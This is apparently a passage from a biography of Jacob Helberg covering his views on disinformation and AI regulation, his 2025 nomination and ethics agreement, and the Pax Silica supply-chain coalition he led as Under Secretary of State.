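Helberg's views on what platforms should remove are harder to reconcile. In *The Wires of War*, he classed the false claims about the 2020 election as "domestic disinformation" and blamed Trump for encouraging them. In June 2024, he told The Epoch Times that the big platforms had broadened their definitions of misinformation, and that most had become "way too censorious" and hostile to "emerging theories and particularly conservative viewpoints".

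His work at Google offers a partial defence. Helberg told the Washington Post, in the article the Daily Herald reprinted, that he created an internal "Good Neighbor Policy" there, which used software to find news sites that misrepresented their owners or country of origin. Colleagues jokingly called it JacobCare. Like Google's published rules for News, it targeted concealment rather than false claims. Someone could favour such rules and still consistently object when platforms began to judge whether claims about politics or medicine were true.

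He could also distinguish foreign from domestic speech, treating a hostile state's power over what Americans see as a security problem and Americans' own arguments as protected speech. In 2024 he still complained that TikTok promoted antisemitic content, which he blamed on its ties to the Chinese government.

But the book also applied the word "disinformation" to Americans repeating false claims about their own election, even when no foreign state was involved. When Jewish Insider asked Helberg whether Trump's stance on the 2020 election concerned him, he declined to say. His published answers don't show whether he changed his mind about the election or about how platforms should treat such claims, or decided that other issues mattered more.

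### His advice on AI

In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, and directed federal agencies to address bias and national security risks. Helberg wanted Trump to repeal it. He told Forbes that existing laws already governed AI appropriately and that "a morass of red tape" would harm the United States in its competition with China.

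This fits poorly with his case for a preventive rule against TikTok. Existing laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products mostly punish harm after it has happened. The reporting rule in Biden's order was preventive, since it let officials learn about a dangerous model early. Helberg could answer that the cases differ because TikTok's owner was subject to a rival government, whereas rules on American developers would slow down his own country. That reply is strongest if the main danger from AI is that China gets ahead, but it is much weaker as an answer to concerns about accidents or misuse involving American models.

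According to Forbes, his position put him at odds with some prominent Silicon Valley leaders who had supported him on TikTok, though Forbes did not name them in its video report. The investor Vinod Khosla, who signed the TikTok advertisement with him, disagreed with him about the election. The Epoch Times reported that Khosla hosted a fundraiser for Biden in May 2024, but that does not show what he thought of the AI order. Many other investors were closer to Helberg's view, and some venture capitalists and start-up founders argued that heavy regulation would help the largest companies at their expense.

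Trump rescinded Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025. The Revolving Door Project wrote that Helberg "got exactly what he wanted". He did, but it is less clear that he caused the repeal, since Forbes had described it as Trump's plan, which Helberg was advocating. Trump did at least listen to Helberg, and thanked him by name in a video for the Hill and Valley Forum for a "very productive" meeting on AI.

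### Nomination and hearing

Trump announced on 10 December 2024 that he would nominate Helberg as Under Secretary of State for Economic Growth, Energy, and the Environment, the post's title at the time. The job covers trade, technology, energy, food security and environmental issues, according to The Advocate's *Trump appoints gay tech executive who previously supported Pete Buttigieg*. Trump called Helberg "a successful technology executive", but Forbes had written five months earlier that Helberg had never built a successful technology company or led a major fund. Forbes's description was closer to the public record, because his industry jobs had been in policy and advice.

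Helberg also advised the White House Council of Economic Advisers before he took up the State Department post, according to the Milken Institute, which gives no dates. The job presumably let him work for the administration while he waited for Senate confirmation. The missing dates matter a little because he was still advising Palantir in May 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Palantir Adviser to Keep SpaceX, OpenAI Stakes in Trump Role* (2025) called him a former adviser that month, but in a letter signed four days earlier he had promised to resign only once the Senate confirmed him.

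At his hearing on 10 June 2025, Helberg told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that countries using AI were economically "leaping ahead of others". He compared the change to the Industrial Revolution, when the gap between rich and poor countries widened sharply. He said that "economic security is national security" would be his guiding idea.

He set out three priorities:

- **Supply chains.** He would build a secure technology supply chain around "flagship projects", with help from the US International Development Finance Corporation, which finances projects abroad.
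- **Investment in the United States.** He would speed up the investments that foreign companies and governments had promised. His examples were the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC's expansion in Arizona, a lithium project in Nevada and a gas export project in Alaska.
- **Exports.** He would open foreign markets to American companies, sell more American oil, gas and nuclear energy, and oppose unfair trade by Chinese state-backed firms.

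The supply chain plan came almost directly from the "back-end" half of his book, which covers hardware. His statement left out the "front-end" half, which covers what people see online, and did not mention disinformation.

### Three votes

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee first voted on Helberg's nomination on 18 June, approving it by voice vote without debate, according to the transcript, *Business Meeting* (2025). Five Democrats asked the clerk to record them as opposed: Chris Murphy, Jeff Merkley, Brian Schatz, Chris Van Hollen and Tammy Duckworth. The same five opposed several other nominees that morning, including the next ambassador to Finland, so their votes are weak evidence that they objected to Helberg in particular.

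In September the committee had to vote again. Republicans had begun changing the Senate's rules to let it confirm many lower-level nominees in one vote, and Democrats were scrutinizing the procedure. Cusick and Bogardus (2025) reported in *Committees approve NOAA, State Department nominees* that Republican leaders sent some nominees back to their committees because of concerns about earlier proxy and voice votes. The committee's Republican chairman, Jim Risch, blamed Democratic delays. Jeanne Shaheen, its senior Democrat, replied that the committee had already done its work and that Republicans wanted "a foolproof plan" to push more nominees through.

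On 17 September the committee approved Helberg in a group of 13, by 12 votes to 9. Shaheen voted for the group. The Democrats Chris Coons and Jacky Rosen voted against it but then asked the clerk to record them as a yes on Helberg, according to the transcript of that day's *Business Meeting* (2025). Counted that way, he had 14 votes to 7, with three Democrats in favour.

The full Senate confirmed Helberg on 7 October 2025 by 51 votes to 47, again in a group vote. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025) lists him among the nominees, and Bloomberg Government's *Senate Confirms 107 Trump Nominees After Battle Over Backlog* (2025) puts the group at 107. It was the second group to pass under the new rules, and it included the former American football player Herschel Walker as ambassador to the Bahamas. Senators did not vote on Helberg separately that day, so the narrow margin mainly reflects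 the fight over Trump's nominees as a whole. The September committee vote is a better guide to what senators thought of him.

Wikipedia gives 16 October as the day Helberg took office. The Washington Blade's *Vance swears in gay State Department official* (2025) reports that Vice President Vance swore him in on 17 October. Both dates may be right, since officials often take the oath privately and hold a ceremony later.

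### The ethics agreement

Before the hearing, Helberg had to explain how he would avoid conflicts of interest. His letter of 5 May 2025 to the State Department's acting legal adviser, published as the Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Undertakings* (2025), is the main document on his investments. According to the Revolving Door Project, his financial disclosure report listed 1,614 entries worth at least $112 million and possibly more than $426 million. Such reports also cover a spouse's assets.

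Helberg agreed to resign as adviser to Palantir's chief executive and as a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, and to stop all business at Outbuild. For a year after leaving Palantir, he would stay out of any matter in which the company was a party, such as a contract or a dispute, unless ethics officials authorized him to take part. The same rule applied to the think tank, and to each former client for a year after he last worked for that client.

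He and Rabois also had 90 days from his confirmation to sell holdings in Palantir, Alphabet, Nvidia, Microsoft, hundreds of other public companies and dozens of private funds, as well as direct stakes in 15 private companies.

The couple kept the interests that Rabois had earned as an investor at Founders Fund and Khosla Ventures. These included "carried interest", a share of a fund's profits that its managers receive if its investments do well. Through the funds, the couple still had a financial interest in OpenAI, SpaceX, Anduril, the payments company Stripe and several hundred others. They had to sell their direct holdings in a few of these companies, including Varda Space Industries and the manufacturer Hadrian, but could still profit from them through the funds.

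The agreement relies on recusal for the assets they kept, meaning that Helberg stays out of certain decisions. A federal criminal law bars officials from working on a "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or their spouse's. This covers decisions about a named company or, in the letter's words, "a discrete and identifiable class of companies". Helberg would therefore have to stay out of a government review of a foreign investment in Anduril, and probably also out of work on a rule written for the few companies that build the largest AI models. A broad tariff or general trade strategy would usually fall outside the ban.

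The letter describes a "heightened risk" of conflict in AI software, space technology, cybersecurity, digital currencies, renewable energy and several other sectors. Helberg agreed to have State Department ethics officials screen his work and to share no non-public information with Rabois. He must also stay out of matters affecting Khosla Ventures itself while Rabois works there.

Helberg later declared in the Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Agreement Compliance Certification* that he had resigned from his posts, sold everything he had promised to sell and received no waivers. A deliberately false answer on the form is a crime. The form does not list the matters he has recused himself from, so outsiders cannot use it to check how often he does so.

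### Objections to the investments

Shaw (2025), in *Tech Insider Helberg Poised to Shape U.S. Foreign Policy*, objected that the couple would keep stakes in companies that could benefit from Helberg's work, and that senators had not discussed this substantively at the hearing. Shaw wrongly implied that the nomination advanced that day; the committee voted eight days later. But the transcripts support the larger complaint, since no senator raised the investments before either committee vote. Bloomberg Law noted that three of the companies, SpaceX, Neuralink and the Boring Company, were Elon Musk businesses, while Musk's Department of Government Efficiency was working inside the administration.

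Helberg's main defense is the agreement. The State Department's ethics official advised him that Rabois could keep the fund interests on these conditions, and that recusals would "not substantially limit" his ability to do the job. There is also a practical case for letting Rabois keep them, since carried interest is hard to sell and he could keep receiving more of it for as long as he worked in venture capital.

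The assurance about recusals is the weakest part of this defence. The letter supports it with examples of the work Helberg expected to do, which include oil and gas exports, critical minerals, Chinese lending and sanctions, but not AI or computer chips. Five weeks later he told the Senate that a secure technology supply chain would come "first and foremost", and in December 2025 he launched Pax Silica, an initiative on supply chains for AI. The holdings he kept include OpenAI, Mariana Minerals and Substrate, which the letter lists under lithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips.

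None of this shows that he broke the rules. A programme that affects whole industries in many countries may be too broad to count as a particular matter, and then the law lets him run it even if some of those companies gain. But if the decision were which mine or factory receives public money, and the couple's funds held a stake in a bidder, he would have to leave it to someone else.

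## Work as Under Secretary of State (since October 2025)

A few months before Helberg took over the office, the State Department had planned to enlarge it. Congress first authorized an Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs in 1946 and made the post permanent in 1972, according to the State Department's *Under Secretaries for Economic Growth, Energy, and the Environment*. The longer title, Under Secretary for Economic Growth, Energy, and the Environment, dates from 2011. The post covers international policy on economic growth, energy, agriculture, the ocean, the environment, and science and technology.

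The State Department's 2025 *Congressional Notification Transmittal Letter* said that the under secretary would also oversee the bureaus for cyberspace and digital policy and for global health security, and supervise the sanctions office day to day. The department also planned to close its energy bureau and move that bureau's work on critical minerals to the economic bureau, which already reported to the under secretary. Minerals, energy, sanctions and digital policy are most of what a diplomat would need to run a supply chain programme for AI.

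The return to the short title has been inconsistent. By January 2026 Helberg was appearing in public as Under Secretary for Economic Affairs, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Advancing National Security through Commercial Diplomacy* (2026), the official page for his February hearing, still used the long title. The House passed a bill, *HR 5248*, that would write the long title into law. The short title describes Helberg's priorities better than his duties, because the 2025 plan kept the bureau for oceans and the environment under him.

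### The Pax Silica declaration

Helberg launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025, eight weeks after taking office. It is a US-led coalition for economic security, the policy of treating supply chains, investment and technology as matters of national defence. The coalition covers critical minerals, energy, semiconductors, advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by ITIF, a Washington technology think tank. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that the State Department had always presented it as primarily about AI, although some Indian commentators took it for a club of chip makers.

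The founding document, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, commits governments to very little. In its opening, they "affirm" a shared commitment to prosperity and economic security and "recognize" that reliable supply chains are indispensable. This is the language of a political statement, not a treaty, so the declaration is unlikely to be legally binding.

Helberg explained in more detail what members had signed up for on 29 January 2026, in a talk and interview transcribed as the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). Members would agree on what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, so that Washington would not "wake up tomorrow" to find that a foreign military owned a partner's biggest port. They would also discuss dumping, in which a country floods the market to push down prices whenever competitors arise. He said the partners accepted this "notionally" and that there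 was "still a long ways to go", so the first signatories had mostly agreed to negotiate. Helberg also said the United States was asking partners to adopt "pretty strict standards", which he did not specify.

### Who has joined

Seven countries signed at the launch: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Taiwan, the European Union, Canada and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, attended as guests, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates became the eighth and ninth members in mid-January 2026.

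India joined Pax Silica on 20 February, during the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Helberg travelled there for the ceremony, and Lokmat Times took the headline of *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026) from his speech. He also signed a US-India joint statement on AI during the visit.

The largest group signed the Pax Silica declaration around a summit in Washington on 25 June. The European Commission signed that week on behalf of the EU, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that Helberg announced nine new parties, but MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), from a day later, lists ten new countries. One may have signed after Helberg spoke.

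By August, ITIF counted 25 signatories. If ten had joined by February and nine or ten more in June, another five or six must have signed at other times. The State Department introduced a separate AI Opportunity Statement in June, which had its own list of 35 signatories.

Taiwan, the home of TSMC, the world's leading contract chip maker, was the most important non-signatory in the first months, though it took part. Helberg told Hudson he thought the group accounted for 76 percent of the world's chip manufacturing capacity, but it is unclear whether he was counting Taiwan.

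### Helberg's case for it

At Hudson, Helberg said Washington had long held a "comfortable, naive assumption" that economic integration would bring political stability, but that rivals had instead turned supply chains into weapons. He had made the same argument about hardware in *The Wires of War*, and as under secretary he had a policy to go with it.

He divided the AI race into three contests: to invent the best technology, to win the largest market share, and to secure the supply chain. The first two depend on the third, because a shortage of minerals or chips would slow the construction of data centres and leave American companies with less computing power for new models. Few countries have mines, refineries, chip factories and good ports, so a single country cannot easily fix a shortage alone. Singapore, for example, makes about 10% of the world's semiconductors by his figures and runs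 some of the most advanced ports.

Helberg wanted the private sector "in the driver's seat". Governments would remove regulatory obstacles, protect intellectual property and negotiate preferential access to markets, but would not run the projects themselves. His model was Amazon, which predicts demand and moves stock in advance. He thought AI agents could do the same for minerals and chips, and promised to start with small pilots and "scale what works".

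On 24 February he made this argument to the House Foreign Affairs Committee as its only witness. "I came here to speak to you about survival," he said, as quoted in New India Abroad's *U.S. pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*. He said the question was who would control the industrial foundations of AI and who would have to depend on them, and that the coalition would "outcompete coercive systems without becoming them". He promised joint requests for proposals, in which several governments would invite companies to bid on linking ports, railways and highways with secure data systems.

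He also told the committee that the economies of Pax Silica countries were growing by an average of 4.7% a year, against 1.5% for the G7 group of rich democracies. The comparison is poor evidence for the initiative, because it was only ten weeks old and had just admitted fast-growing India.

### Israel and Qatar

Helberg toured Israel, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in January 2026, and afterwards presented the coalition as a contribution to peace in the region. He said in Jewish Insider's *Jacob Helberg is betting AI will be a bridge* (2026) that it was "the first time that Israel and Qatar have been brought under the same framework". He argued that "shared supply chains are more important than shared ideologies". Governments that disagree about almost everything else can still want chips, energy and investment, and can work together on those without first settling their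 other disputes.

This is a reasonable start, but a smaller achievement than it sounds. Each government signed a statement drafted around an American initiative, which is much easier than the two governments making a deal with each other.

The argument also fits poorly with what he said at Hudson two weeks after the trip. If it was naive to expect trade to stabilize relations with China, he needs to explain why shared supply chains would stabilize relations between Israel and Qatar. He could answer that both countries are American partners and that neither is trying to make the other dependent. That would be a fair distinction, but it would mean that their ties to Washington, more than the supply chain, hold the two countries together.

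### Tariffs, Greenland and Canada

Legis1's *State Department's Helberg Pitches "Pax Silica" to House Foreign Affairs Panel* described the central tension of the February hearing as the administration's pursuit of economic partnerships while it imposed aggressive tariffs and made territorial threats towards Greenland and Canada. It cited Politico's reporting that Canada and European diplomats had doubts about Pax Silica for this reason. Helberg did not dwell on the point in his opening testimony, and told the committee he had not come to speak about tariffs.

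Helberg had already been asked about this at Hudson, where Politico's Daniella Cheslow asked whether Trump's "erratic foreign policy" was making it harder to recruit allies. "Absolutely not," Helberg replied. He said Trump's foreign policy had "enabled this entire effort" and that tariffs were probably the biggest source of American leverage. He said Americans are 5% of the world's consumers but account for 30% of its consumption, so other countries badly want access to the US market. He added that foreign leaders respected and liked Trump, especially in Israel and the Gulf, but did not mention Greenland or Canada.

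Events since then partly support him, since tariffs evidently did not stop governments from joining. The EU signed five months later, although he had told the same audience that it was in "incredibly ill health" and that the two sides "deeply diverge" on AI.

But signing a general statement is easy. The strongest objection to the initiative is mainly about what comes next, and Helberg's answer does not meet it. He wants partners to rebuild mines, factories and ports around American customers over many years. A government that has just faced a tariff threat may reasonably wonder whether this would leave it exposed to Washington instead of Beijing. Helberg told Hudson that rivals use dependency "as a leash", but he also describes tariffs as leverage, which gives partners a reason to ask whether the United States would use their dependency the same way.

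Legis1 also reported a more practical criticism from CSIS, a think tank Helberg was once affiliated with. CSIS said that by dismantling its foreign aid agency, USAID, the United States had lost programmes that helped American trade and investment in Africa. Helberg had said he wanted to move minerals from Africa to refineries elsewhere.

### Regulation, risk and the race with China

Helberg has opposed AI regulation in office, as he did during the 2024 campaign. "We believe in AI opportunity, not AI trepidation," he told the House committee, and he promised to resist other countries' "burdensome regulations" that apply beyond their borders. At Hudson he said the EU's AI law "basically ensures that they're not going to have an AI industry". The June statement commits its signatories to the same approach, favoring pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex.

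Helberg has said less about the dangers of AI itself. At Hudson, he discussed the risks of shortages, dependence on rivals and the leakage of technology to hostile buyers, but did not raise accidents or the loss of human control over AI systems. He acknowledged that every export slightly reduces the United States' lead, but thought "exquisite technology that no one uses" would not win the race.

Helberg came closest to defending a safety measure in July 2026, after brief curbs on foreign access to Fable and Mythos, two powerful Anthropic models. In *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*, an interview for the South China Morning Post, he told Seth (2026) that the curbs were meant to keep infrastructure safe. The curbs were a preventive restriction on an American developer, the kind of rule he had opposed in 2024. The two positions are compatible if he opposes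 limits on what companies build but accepts limits on foreign access.

Helberg's public line on China, or at least his department's, hardened over the year. In January he said Pax Silica was "not a China strategy, it's an America strategy". A journalist asked him whether several countries with good relations with Beijing, including Kazakhstan, were too uncommitted to join. He said probably not, because to compete "you have to meet people where they are". Kazakhstan had joined by August. That month, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026), the State Department prepared a letter telling the 35 signatories of the AI statement that they must choose between the American coalition and a Chinese one. Countries that joined on the January terms might feel that the terms had changed.

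### Money and projects

On 26 March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. It hoped private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add more. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the money Congress had approved or the department had spent. The full sum would be about a thirtieth of the $7.5 billion Congress had already given the Pentagon for supply chain investments.

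The project closest to Helberg's own ideas is the "Silicon Highway", a cargo-checking system that would begin in Panama. It would work roughly as follows:

- The system would gather cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, and use cryptography to verify each shipment.
- AI software would look for discrepancies and estimate how risky each shipment was.
- Qualifying cargo would move through faster, and customs officers could concentrate their inspections on the rest.

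National customs law would still govern the final decisions. But a faster lane is valuable, so it matters who qualifies, how a company corrects a mistaken risk score and who can see the commercial data. The department's guidance to applicants covered conflicts of interest and technical standards but did not settle all of these questions.

The department invited bids on 12 August and closed applications eight days later, which probably favoured companies that already had a proposal. It described a commitment of up to $50 million for Panama and possible expansion to other countries, but the public listing showed total funding of $0. Bureaucracy Times thought the discrepancy needed explaining but did not prove anything improper. As of 17 November, it had not confirmed a winner or a start date.

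The Philippine project is much bigger and has met much more opposition. The Philippine government has agreed to develop an industrial hub at New Clark City, about two hours from Manila, covering roughly 3,000 football fields. Officials estimate that it could use up to 90 million litres of water a day. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that more than 70 organizations have formed a network against it. They fear shortages of water and electricity and the displacement of hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. Others worry that the Philippines could lose jurisdiction over the site, a charge Helberg addressed in *Philippines, sovereignty, Pax Silica Industrial Hub* (Seth, 2026). His arguments about efficiency and secure supply do not address the local objections, which concern who would suffer the shortages and displacement.

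ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* argued that the United States needs support and investment from partner governments and private companies. By late 2026 Pax Silica had named projects, but as far as public records showed, the American contribution was still mostly a stated intention.

### The San Francisco Declaration

Helberg convened a "Founders Retreat" in San Francisco, where the first ten member governments signed a second declaration on 15 November 2026. They were the seven original signatories plus Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India. Maxwell reported that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were likely to follow within days.

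The new text is more specific than the first. It identifies the assets to protect as sensitive technologies, including the knowledge needed to make them, and critical infrastructure such as ports, energy systems and communications networks. Helberg had asked for these shared definitions in January. The governments also planned five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security. He had promised working groups in January too, so the coalition took most of a year to reach this stage.

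The declaration does not name China, but Chinese state media saw China as its target. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the group an "exclusive small circle" that was politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain. "Exclusive" does not fit well with the coalition's growth from seven members to 25, though the August letter gives the complaint some support.

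The Senate Appropriations Committee has asked the State Department for a strategy that covers Pax Silica. Helberg was still Under Secretary in early December 2026 and will probably have to defend the programme's budget to a Congress that Democrats will control from January 2027.
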